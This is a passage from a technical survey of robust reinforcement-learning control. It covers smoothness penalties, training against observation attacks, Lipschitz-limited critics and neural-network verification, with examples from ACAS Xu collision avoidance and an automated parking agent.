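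His own method, L2C2, penalises the difference between the action in s and the action at a random point in a box around s. The size of the box is the distance the state moved in the last step, and the penalty weakens toward the edges of the box. L2C2's return on the same robot was 2,763, although the actions were only slightly smoother than without any penalty. L2C2 also penalises changes in the value function, but removing that penalty made little difference. This fits the derivation above, because V does not depend on the action and smoothing V does not by itself change which action is preferred.

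Two successors of CAPS define smoothness differently. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the difference between consecutive actions, so it allows actions to change at a steady rate. ASAP pulls each action toward a prediction from the preceding state. None of these penalties limits the size of the actions, so *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) adds a term that keeps each rotor near the thrust needed for hovering.

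Lee and colleagues argue that smoothing the actor treats only a symptom. If the critic's preferred action still jumps, the actor's two objectives conflict, and the actor has to give up return to stay smooth. Their measurements support the claim that smoothing the actor leaves the underlying problem in place. The walker's critic was almost as irregular with CAPS as without it, having a proper peak in 16% of states compared with 14% before. On the lander, adding CAPS to PAVE did not improve results further. The loss of return is less certain, since all three actor penalties raised the walker's average return in the *POISE* experiments.

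Mysore and colleagues chose to penalise the actor because a critic can be a poor guide to the true value. Their penalty acts on the network that the machine will run, and it adds little training time. POISE computes the full curvature matrix, so it needs more computation as the number of actions grows, and it has been tested with at most eight. Stronger actor penalties can also narrow the gap with POISE. At ten times its published weight, Grad-CAPS nearly matched POISE on the hopper, with a score of 0.58 against 0.56 and a return of 3,074 against 3,208. On four other tasks, the scores of Grad-CAPS and PAVE stayed at least 1.4 times as high as that of POISE, even with larger weights.

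All of these studies measured return and smoothness, but none counted constraint violations. This omission matters because a controller can look smooth while it lets the machine drift away. In the worked example, doubling the critic's curvature reduces the control cost due to sensor noise from 0.019 to 0.007 per step, but raises the control cost of recovering from x = 1 with a perfect sensor from 1.95 to 3.26. At five times the correct curvature, the gain is only 0.16, and x grows by about 4% per step.

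## Training critics and policies to withstand noise

PAVE and POISE stabilise the critic's preferred action without assuming a particular sensor error. Other methods train for the sensor error the designer expects. They penalise changes in the controller's output within the perturbation set, train the policy against an adversary, learn a separate critic for the worst case, or limit the critic's slope. The main results below cover return, smoothness or mission success, but not constraint violations.

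### Penalising changes inside the perturbation set

If sensor errors barely change the action distribution, they cannot cost much return. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues turned this bound into a training penalty for three algorithms. One is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), whose actor samples actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, and whose critic estimates V instead of Q. For each visited state, the penalty is

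½ max over o in B(s) of (μ(o) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(o) − μ(s)).

The total variation distance between the action distributions for the true state and for the worst permitted observation is at most the square root of half their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If a single action has a standard deviation of 0.2 and an error shifts its mean by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.125 and the total variation distance is at most 0.25.

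DDPG outputs a single action, so its penalty is a multiple of the largest distance ‖π(o) − π(s)‖ within B(s).

A DQN has no actor, so the penalty acts on the critic. If a* is the action with the highest estimate in the true state, the penalty is

max{ max over o in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q̂(o, a) − Q̂(o, a*)], −c },

where c is a small positive constant. In the earlier braking example, the error that makes the car coast gives a difference of +0.1, and training pushes it down. Once braking leads by at least c for every permitted observation, the penalty has no further effect. It ignores errors that shift all estimates equally, so it suits a critic that chooses between actions but not one that triggers a safety filter at a fixed threshold.

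Each penalty requires a search for the worst observation. For PPO and DDPG, plain gradient ascent from the true state fails because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search steps or use a convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on the penalty over the whole perturbation set. The noisy search can miss the worst observation, while the relaxation always accounts for it but may give a bound larger than the true maximum.

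PPO was tested on three simulated robots, with ε limiting the perturbation of each normalised coordinate separately. The table gives the return without attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The last column shows results for PPO trained with perturbed observations in half of its steps and no penalty.

| Robot | ε | Plain PPO | With penalty (noisy search) | Trained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
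| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 174 / 42 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | −11 / −12 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 234 / 98 |

Random errors within the same limits hardly affected plain PPO. The walker still scored 4,480 and the humanoid 5,648, so testing with random noise would not have shown how vulnerable these controllers were to attack. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per setting to check that the improvement was not due to chance, and the penalised agents' median and quartile returns under attack were consistently higher.

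The choice of search can greatly affect the return under attack. With DDPG on an inverted pendulum at ε = 0.3, the strongest attack lowered the return from 1,000 to 92. The penalty raised the return under attack to 423 with the noisy search and to 1,000 with the relaxation. The relaxed penalty takes a constant factor more computation than evaluating the penalty at one observation. Neither search needs extra simulation.

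RADIAL (2021) also builds its penalty from guaranteed output bounds. It computes them by interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Li and colleagues retrained RADIAL in their December 2025 study of the tension between return and robustness. On a four-legged robot at ε = 0.15, its return fell from 4,358 to 2,364 under the worst of six attacks, while plain PPO's fell below −3,000. On the walker at ε = 0.05, RADIAL's return was only 2,531 even without attack, compared with 4,662 for plain PPO.

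### Training against a learned adversary

A penalty on action changes applies equally to harmless and dangerous changes. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead trains the policy on perturbed observations that lower the return. The adversary is a second network trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the controller's reward. It outputs a shift Δ to the state s, and the algorithm projects s + Δ onto the perturbation set. Training alternates between improving the adversary against a fixed policy and improving the policy against a fixed adversary.

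The learned adversary treats the controller as part of its environment, so it does not need the policy's gradients. It is also stronger than the earlier attacks. An earlier attack made a running cheetah robot and a four-legged robot stop, while the learned adversary made them move backwards and collect a large negative reward.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a policy fails under attack: the neural network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, or the policy itself may leave no room for error. Their grid world, described earlier, has only the second problem. Penalties make the network smoother but do not teach the agent to keep away from the traps. ATLA can, and they got their best results by combining it with a penalty.

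The adversary needs its own simulated experience, so training takes twice as much simulation as ordinary PPO if the two alternating phases are equally long.

When Li and colleagues trained policies only against the strongest adversary, the trade-off was the same on the cheetah as on the robots described earlier. At ε = 0.15, the lowest return under six attacks rose from −213 to 1,079, but the return without attack fell from 5,048 to 1,412.

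Their alternative, BAR-PPO, uses a weaker adversary. It picks the observation that changes the action distribution most, measured by KL divergence, instead of the one that lowers the return most. The policy maximises its return under this adversary, and a second term in the objective rewards return without attack. Even without the second term, the return without attack was 75% to 156% higher than after training against the strongest adversary. The lowest return under attack also rose, by 4% on the hopper and by 61% to 209% on the other three robots. These results fit Li and colleagues' explanation that the strongest adversary makes good policies harder for gradient methods to reach.

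### A critic for the worst case

An algorithm can also estimate the damage without training an adversary. The worst-case Bellman equation gives the target for such a critic. For a policy that outputs a single action, it is

y = r + γ min over o′ in B(s′) of Q̂_w(s′, π(o′)).

The critic receives the true next state s′, which a simulator can supply. A cost critic would use the maximum instead of the minimum.

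In the earlier example of a machine whose sensor reads 0.2 too low, an ordinary critic returns a cost of 0 at x = 4.9. If 0.2 is the largest permitted error, the worst-case cost is 0.778 at the next state, x = 4.94, and 0.99 × 0.778 = 0.77 at x = 4.9. Training an actor on the worst-case critic therefore favors pushing harder near the boundary.

WocaR (2022) estimates worst-case values for training the policy and adds a KL penalty like the one for PPO above. This requires another value estimate and a search over observations for each target. However, choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates favours underestimates, just as choosing the highest favours overestimates, and bootstrapping passes this bias on to earlier states.

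The table shows Li and colleagues' comparison. Each entry gives the return without attack and the lowest return under six attacks for the median agent of 17 training runs. SA-PPO is Zhang and colleagues' penalised PPO.

| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | Cheetah, ε = 0.15 | Four-legged robot, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
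| Strongest adversary only | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

WocaR's worst-case estimates gave no consistent advantage over SA-PPO's simpler penalty. WocaR did clearly better on the cheetah and slightly better on the walker, but worse on the other two robots. BAR-PPO had the highest return under attack on all four, although it is Li and colleagues' own method and its lead on the hopper is small. Returns also varied widely between episodes, with BAR-PPO's 2,699 on the walker having a standard deviation of 1,192. Even BAR-PPO lost about a third of its clean return on the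 cheetah and almost two thirds on the hopper.

### Limiting the critic's slope

A gradient penalty makes the critic itself flatter. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, trained a PPO critic with the loss

½ (V̂(s) − R̄)² + λ ‖∇V̂(s)‖₁²,

where R̄ is the usual target and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm ‖∇V̂‖₁ adds up the absolute slopes in all coordinates. If the slopes are 2, −1 and 3, and every coordinate can be off by 0.1, the estimate can change by about 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The penalty therefore targets the critic's sensitivity to an error that is bounded in each coordinate.

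However, the method is designed for changed dynamics, such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor, not observation noise. When it computes the actor's update, it replaces the value of the next state s′ with the lowest value in a small box around s′. This assumes that the robot is in a worse state and that its sensors report that state correctly. With a sensor error, the robot is still in s′ but acts on a false reading. The two worst cases can differ completely. For example, a sensor error has no effect on a policy that ignores its readings, but that policy's value in the worst nearby state is lower wherever V has a slope.

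Chen and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot for 30 million steps with four random seeds per setting. Each search for the worst nearby state took ten gradient steps. They then tested the policies in 121 environments with different masses and friction. The table shows the return in the normal environment and in the worst environment at the edge of the tested range.

| Size of the box in training | Search only | Search and gradient penalty |
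|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5,998 / 3,764 | 6,985 / 4,223 |
| 0.007 | 469 / 266 | 6,942 / 3,899 |
| 0.01 | 181 / 153 | 3,076 / 2,124 |

Plain PPO scored 6,340 and 4,005, so the full method's worst-case return at the best setting was only about 5% higher. The gradient penalty's clearest benefit was preventing training from collapsing when the box was large. The search exploits steep errors in the critic, and the penalty reduces the number of these errors.

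The researchers also trained a controller for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and estimated how sharply its networks' outputs change with their inputs. The strongest penalty lowered the critic's local Lipschitz constant from 5.3 to 0.18, but the actor's only from 57 to 41. This fits the earlier result that a critic's slope in the state does not by itself determine how sharply the action changes.

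Robustness did not improve steadily with flatness either. For a bounding gait, the second-strongest penalty raised the reward under normal conditions from 11.3 to 14.2 but lowered it from 9.0 to 3.1 in the worst environment at the edge of the range. For trotting, plain PPO did best at the edge of the range, with a reward of 12.4. When the real robot carried 2 or 4 kg, a weak penalty made its actions smoother from step to step at all three commanded speeds and improved velocity tracking in three of the six tests. None of the experiments added errors to the observations, so they do not show whether a flatter critic helps against noisy sensors.

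Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network instead. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the designer can set a different limit by rescaling the output. Unlike a gradient penalty, which acts only near the training data, this limit holds everywhere, including at the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, where a correct cost critic has to be steep. Chen and colleagues chose a local penalty partly because impacts, such as a foot striking the ground, make the dynamics change abruptly.

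### Two measures of sensitivity that disagree

Different measures of a critic's sensitivity can lead to opposite conclusions about whether training has reduced it. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained drones to avoid moving obstacles and compared a plain DDPG critic with one trained against an adversary that disturbs the drone's actions. The table compares normal observations with adversarial ones at ε = 0.25.

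| Critic | Estimated Lipschitz constant, normal / adversarial | 95th percentile of the gradient's size, normal / adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0.52 / 0.44 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
| Action-robust DDPG | 6.05 / 5.58 | 8.07 / 8.40 |

Under adversarial observations, the action-robust critic's estimated constant fell by 8%, which indicates lower sensitivity, but the 95th percentile of its gradient rose by 4%, which indicates higher sensitivity.

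Panda and colleagues estimated the constant from pairs of neighbouring samples, while the gradient gives the slope at a single point. The slope of f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), for example, reaches 6, but over a distance of 0.5 the function changes by at most 0.7, or 1.4 per unit. The sine term matters when the sensor's error is 0.001 but hardly at all when it is 0.5. Engineers should therefore measure how much the output changes for errors of the size the sensor makes.

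The estimated Lipschitz constant of 6.05 is also too low to be a safe upper bound, unless it and the measured gradients use different input scales. A Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the gradient at every point, and 5% of the measured gradients exceeded 8.

The action-robust critic was also about 12 times as steep as the plain one. Part of the difference may come from scale, since a critic that predicts returns ten times as large is also ten times as steep. Either way, training for robustness to disturbed actions did not produce a flat critic.

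### Whether robustness must cost clean performance

Researchers disagree about whether making a controller robust to false readings must reduce its return when readings are correct. A three-state example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that it sometimes must. Li and colleagues assume that realistic errors rarely change the best action, so they attribute any loss of return to the training method.

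Their experiments support part of this claim. BAR-PPO had a higher clean return than plain PPO on the hopper and the walker, and SA-PPO nearly matched plain PPO on the four-legged robot while raising the lowest return under attack from −3,107 to 2,355. A designer can therefore gain a lot of robustness with little loss of clean return, and avoid the heavy losses that come from training only against the strongest adversary. Li and colleagues also built a very small problem with a known best policy, where about a third of the starting policies still ended up as poor policies after training against the strongest adversary.

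These results do not show that the trade-off is always an artefact of training. On the cheetah and the four-legged robot, every robust method had a lower clean return than plain PPO. The best possible clean return also cannot be determined from the benchmark, so beating PPO may only mean that PPO had not found the best policy. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid result suggests the same, since a penalty that restricts the policy raised clean return by 26%.

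Li and colleagues' assumption also fails in many continuous control tasks, including the earlier example with quadratic costs. In that example, a lower gain reduces the effect of noise but slows recovery from a real disturbance. A better training algorithm can't remove this tradeoff for a controller that acts on a single reading, but memory can reduce it by improving the controller's estimate of the state.

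*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (October 2025) instead sets some of the network's weights to zero. The paper bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the sizes of its weight matrices. Setting a weight to zero never increases the size of its matrix, so pruning can tighten the resulting bound on the lost return but never loosen it. The proof applies only while the remaining weights stay fixed, because further training can enlarge them and loosen the bound.

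The title overstates the result, because a network's actual sensitivity can rise while the bound on it falls. For example, a network might have two identical hidden units that each pass on the input x, and an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, so input errors have no effect. Removing one output weight makes the output x or −x, so every input error reaches the output at full size. The bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from 2 to 1.4, while the true constant rises from 0 to 1.

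The experiments still suggest that moderate pruning is useful. The researchers pruned PPO networks during training on three simulated robots, with five seeds, and compared them with unpruned SA-PPO. Removing 30% to 50% of the weights on the hopper and walker, and 50% to 70% on the cheetah, gave the best balance between clean return and return under attack. At these levels, returns under attack were 1.1 to 1.6 times as high as without pruning. On the walker, robustness collapsed when they removed more than half of the weights.

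The improvement was less consistent against attacks that follow the critic's value estimate than against attacks that maximise the change in action. The tests also used no learned adversary. In Li and colleagues' comparison, learned attacks lowered SA-PPO's return on the cheetah to 1,443, while the strongest other attack lowered it only to 2,727, so the pruned controllers' worst-case return may be well below the reported figure.

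### How robust training fails

A constant policy incurs no penalty on action changes, because it takes the same action whatever it observes. Measuring robustness by the percentage of return lost can hide this problem. On the four-legged robot, the policy trained only against the strongest adversary lost less than 4% of its return in the worst attack, while BAR-PPO lost 44%. But BAR-PPO still earned 2,825 under that attack, compared with 1,648 for the other policy. Engineers should compare the return under attack and the clean return, not only the percentage lost.

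A strong adversary can also stop a policy from learning. Early in training, the policy acts poorly even with correct readings. If false readings then hide which action suits which state, the rewards give it little information about how to improve. Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents that trained under attack for half of their steps had clean returns of only 174 on the hopper and −11 on the walker. Training under attack at every step lowered these returns to 6 and −113.

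The attack in these runs also modeled the danger poorly. PPO has no critic for Q, so the attack searched for the observation o with the lowest V̂(o). This estimates the value of actually being in state o, not the harm of acting on the false reading o while in state s.

Panda and colleagues avoid a strong early adversary by starting from a trained policy and raising the error ε from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25. This took 2.35 hours on one workstation, in addition to the initial training. At each stage, the method adjusts the critic until the distribution of its temporal-difference errors under attack matches that of the previous stage. The method does not use ordinary regression toward the critic's targets during this phase. Matching the distribution does not ensure accuracy in individual states, because swapping a large error in a safe state with a small one in a dangerous state would leave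 the distribution unchanged.

Robustness may also be limited to the attack used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG on the hopper with an attack that follows the critic's gradient. Its return under the strongest attack was 41, compared with 606 for plain DDPG. Testing a policy with the critic from its own training can also overstate its robustness. Under that test, plain PPO on the humanoid scored 5,495, slightly more than without an attack. The researchers then trained a new critic for the finished policy, made it less sensitive to small changes of action, and used it to choose the perturbed observations. The return fell to 1,036. The first attack had failed because the original critic was a poor guide to which observations would harm the policy.

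Panda and colleagues tested their drones with false satellite-navigation positions that had not occurred in training. With a constant position error, the curriculum-trained drone reached its goal in 99% to 100% of missions. The best of the other robust methods succeeded in about 20% to 24%, less than plain DDPG, which had no robust training. A second attack shifted the position gradually, by up to 8 metres, so that nearby obstacles seemed farther away. Most controllers still reached the goal, but the curriculum-trained drone needed up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative.

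A mission counted as successful if the drone arrived within 500 steps. Panda and colleagues point out that this does not measure collisions, so a drone could score well while passing too close to other aircraft. They also chose which version of their controller to deploy based on its performance in the obstacle-avoidance task, which may have favoured their controller in the comparison.

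## Bounding a critic's output over all possible input errors

Verification proves a bound that holds for every input in the perturbation set. For a critic, the bound gives the lowest and highest values that Q̂(s, a) can take when the true state s lies within the sensor's error of the reading. Attacks can reveal failures but cannot prove that a controller is safe, because an untried attack may still succeed. In the humanoid test described earlier, a second attack succeeded where the first had failed.

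### Interval bounds

Many critics alternate between weighted sums and the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z). Interval propagation passes a range of values through these layers instead of a single number. Suppose a unit computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its lowest value is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1 and its highest is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4. Because relu(z) never falls as z rises, applying it to both ends gives the range after the ReLU, from 0 to 4. Repeating this for every layer gives a range that must contain the critic's output, and takes about twice the computation of an ordinary evaluation.

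Interval propagation can return a range far wider than the critic's true output range. For example, relu(s) − relu(s) is always zero, but if s lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so does each term, and interval propagation returns a range from −0.4 to 0.4. To reach −0.4, s would have to be 0.3 in the first term and 0.7 in the second. The method allows this because it treats the two terms as independent, and the excess width usually grows with every layer. A wide range may therefore mean that the critic is sensitive to sensor error or only that the bound is loose.

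### Linear bounds for an undecided ReLU

Linear bounds preserve some of the missing information by expressing each unit's limits as a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is active and returns z. If u is at most 0, it is inactive and returns 0. If l is negative and u is positive, it is undecided, and two parallel lines enclose its graph:

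uz/(u − l) ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

When s lies between 0.3 and 0.7, both ReLUs in relu(s) − relu(s) are active, so the difference is s − s = 0 and the bound is exact. When s lies between −0.2 and 0.2, each ReLU can be active or inactive, and is bounded below by the line 0.5s and above by the line 0.5s + 0.1. The resulting bounds on the difference are −0.1 and 0.1. This range is too wide, since the true difference is 0, but it is half as wide as the range from interval arithmetic.

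To bound a whole critic, the algorithm works backwards from the output. It replaces each undecided ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until only a weighted sum of the inputs remains. If the reading is o and coordinate i can be off by εᵢ, the lowest possible output is at least

A·o + c − Σᵢ |Aᵢ| εᵢ,

where A holds the resulting weights and c is a constant. With weights of 2 and −1 and errors of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, the last term is 0.4. Each sensor can have its own error limit, and a coordinate that the controller knows exactly has a limit of 0.

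### Exact verification

An exact verifier treats the active and inactive cases of an undecided ReLU separately. Splitting the range from −0.2 to 0.2 at s = 0 makes both ReLUs inactive in one half and active in the other, and the difference is exactly zero in each. But n undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is always fast.

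Reluplex avoids splitting most ReLUs into their two cases. It searches for an input that violates a property, such as "the estimate is at least 5". It begins with values that may break some of the ReLU equations, repairs the equations one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing its equation five times. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units. In the researchers' tests, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. If the search rules out every violation, the property holds. An engineer can find a critic's minimum output to any precision by repeating the search with different thresholds.

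Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitor the rounding error but do not guarantee that it never affects a result. All three methods derive their bounds from the network's weights, whereas randomised smoothing estimates its bounds by sampling.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses the bound to choose actions, rather than only to flag decisions that are sensitive to sensor error. Its method, CARRL, is applied to a trained DQN. At every time step, it computes a linear lower bound on each action's value over all states compatible with the sensor reading, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

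Suppose the reading is 0.5, the largest error is 0.2, and the critic's estimates for two actions are

Q₁ = 10 − 20 relu(s − 0.5) and Q₂ = 8 − relu(s).

The true state can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Action | Estimate at the reading | Exact range | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 12 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.3 to 7.7 | 7.3 to 7.7 |

The ordinary rule picks action 1, because 10 is more than 7.5. CARRL picks action 2, because its value is at least 7.3, while the lower bound for action 1 is only 6.

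The guarantee can lower the average value. Action 1 is better whenever the true state is below 0.63, which is 83% of the range. If all states in the range are equally likely, action 1 has an average value of 9 and action 2 has an average of 7.5. Whether CARRL's cautious choice is worthwhile depends on whether a fall to 6 means something like a slightly longer journey or a small chance of a crash.

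The journal version, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), adds a certificate that bounds how much value the chosen action can lose. In the example, no action can be worth more than 12 and action 2 is worth at least 7.3, so choosing action 2 loses at most 4.7. The largest actual loss is 2.5, when the true state is 0.5. Most of the difference comes from the linear upper bound of 12, because Q₁ never exceeds 10. The rest arises because the certificate compares one action's best value with the other's worst value, which occur in different states.

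A loose bound can also make the controller choose the wrong action. If action 1 were worth 5 + relu(s) − relu(s) and action 2 were worth 4.8, interval propagation would give action 1 a lower bound of 4.6, and the controller would choose action 2 even though action 1 is worth more. This seems to matter little for CARRL. When Everett and colleagues replaced its bounds with tighter ones that take longer to compute, the controller chose the same action in more than 99% of steps for assumed errors below 0.1.

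### CARRL's experiments

Both studies tested CARRL on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The vehicle travelled at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading. The DQN had two layers of 64 units and was trained on correct observations. In the tests, the researchers added errors to the other agent's observed position, either at random or with an attack designed to make the ordinary DQN take its worst action. Each result is an average over 100 episodes for each of five random seeds.

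Under both kinds of error, the ordinary DQN had many more collisions as the errors grew. CARRL had fewer collisions as its assumed error ε increased. Its reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 metres, but dropped sharply above roughly 0.2 metres. At 2 metres, the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal, a failure that a test counting only collisions would miss.

Lütjens and colleagues attribute the problem with large perturbation sets mainly to the critic, whose estimates may be wrong for states unlike any in the training data. They add that a perfect critic could have the same problem, since every action may lead to a collision for some position in a large enough set.

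The second test was cart-pole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps.

| Error in the observations | Ordinary DQN | CARRL | CARRL's assumed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 0.25 (2019 study) | 141 | 180 | 0.05 |
| Attack, up to 0.075 (2020 study) | 105 | 200 | 0.1 |

The certificate applies only when the assumed error is at least as large as the actual one, which is true of the attack but not of the random test. In the random test, all four observations are within 0.05 of the truth in only about one step in 625, so the gain from 141 to 180 is an experimental result and not a consequence of the proof. The certificate also doesn't cover a collision-avoidance run that Lütjens and colleagues use as an illustration. The position errors reached 0.4 metres in each direction and CARRL assumed 0.1, so the true position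 was inside the assumed set in only about one reading in 16. CARRL still avoided the collision that the ordinary DQN had.

For Gaussian sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation, which covers about 95% of readings. If a sensor takes ten independent readings a second, its error would still exceed ε about once every two seconds. The attack in their tests targeted the ordinary DQN's rule for choosing actions, so an attack on CARRL's own rule might do more damage.

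### A certified prediction can still be wrong

CARRL bounds the network's output, and its guarantee about real returns assumes that the critic has learned the optimal values exactly. If the critic is wrong, the verifier's bounds apply to the wrong values. For example, the earlier cost critic for the system x′ = 1.2x + u is correct at x = 4.9 but too smooth to give x = 5.1 a cost above 0.4. For a reading of 5.0 with an error of up to 0.1, a verifier could correctly prove that the estimated cost never exceeds 0.4, although the machine is certain to fail if the true state is 5.1.

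Everett and colleagues propose allowing for a critic that is off by at most α. The lower bound then falls by α and the upper bound rises by α, so the certified loss grows by 2α. With α = 1, the loss of 4.7 in the two-action example becomes 6.7. The choice of action does not change, because every lower bound falls by the same amount. α is hard to determine, because comparing the critic's output with the returns of test runs measures the error in the tested states but does not limit it elsewhere.

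Even a perfect critic predicts only the cost that would follow if all later readings were correct. In the earlier example of a sensor that always reads 0.2 too low, the machine is at x = 4.9 and the policy acts on a reading of 4.7. For every true state from 4.5 to 4.9, a perfect cost critic for this policy gives the chosen action a cost of 0. A verifier would therefore certify a cost of 0, but the machine eventually fails if the bias persists. A controller that recomputed the bound at every step would detect the danger two steps later, when the machine is at 4.98 and full force can still hold it below 5.

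### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a large table that scores each advisory in each situation, with the lowest score being best. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns left or right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that even a reduced table needed over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

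Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. Katz and colleagues checked a version with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores every action, as a DQN's critic does. Its target is known, unlike that of a critic learned by trial and error, so engineers can compare its outputs with the table entry by entry. This comparison does not cover the continuous range of inputs between entries, which is one reason for verification.

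Katz and colleagues tested ten properties with Reluplex:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| A distant, much slower intruder keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Refuted for 35 networks, proved for 1 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
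| Six checks of specific situations, each on one network | Four proved, one refuted, one timed out |

The first property alone took about 110 hours of computation. The researchers later judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. The refutation in the last row revealed a real discrepancy between the networks and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

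Only one set of tests dealt with input error. Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked whether changing every coordinate by up to δ could alter the advisory. For three of the inputs, they proved that no change up to δ = 0.1 could. For the other two, they could prove this at 0.025 but not at 0.05. They could bound the change in scores across all inputs only for smaller networks, because doing so requires comparing two copies of the network.

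None of these properties rules out a collision, which depends on how the aircraft respond over many steps. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined complete encounters under ideal conditions: perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. Within about a minute, their method usually found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other.

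In one of these encounters, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. A system can therefore reduce the average number of collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it. Random testing rarely finds such cases. When the vertical separation was changing, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of only 0.07 collisions.

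Another encounter shows a problem with how the network receives angles. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's relative angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause. The jump also affects how sensor error has to be represented. If a sensor reads 179.9 degrees with an error of up to 0.2 degrees, the true angle could be −179.9 degrees. A range of 0.2 around the reading excludes that value, so the perturbation set has to include angles at both ends of the scale.

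Bak and Tran proved safety for a modified system that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The proof covers ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and still assumes perfect sensors. It does not extend to the original networks without rounding, which failed at 964 feet per second.

### A parking agent that often stood still

Verifiers can also check an actor. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou, an open-source verifier that combines linear programming with case splitting, to check an agent that parks a simulated car. The agent succeeds in 96% of attempts. It receives 61 distance measurements from a laser scanner and signals from the vehicle, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse.

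The researchers selected three situations with a risk of collision and defined two dangerous combinations of outputs for each, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn. With clean readings, the agent produced none of these six combinations. They then added Gaussian noise to the scanner readings, or replaced some of them, and ran 1,000 tests per setting. In almost all cases, dangerous outputs became more common as the noise grew, reaching 11% of tests in one situation with Gaussian noise. At higher noise levels they usually became rarer again because the car stood still more often.

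Bellotti and colleagues regard standing still as useful, because the car can then ask the driver to take over. They suggest that heavy penalties for collisions taught the agent to move only when it was safe. However, the agent had not trained with this noise, and strong Gaussian noise pushed the readings outside their normal range, so stopping may be how the network happens to respond to unfamiliar inputs. A car can usually stop safely while parking, but a drone or a car on a motorway needs a different fallback.

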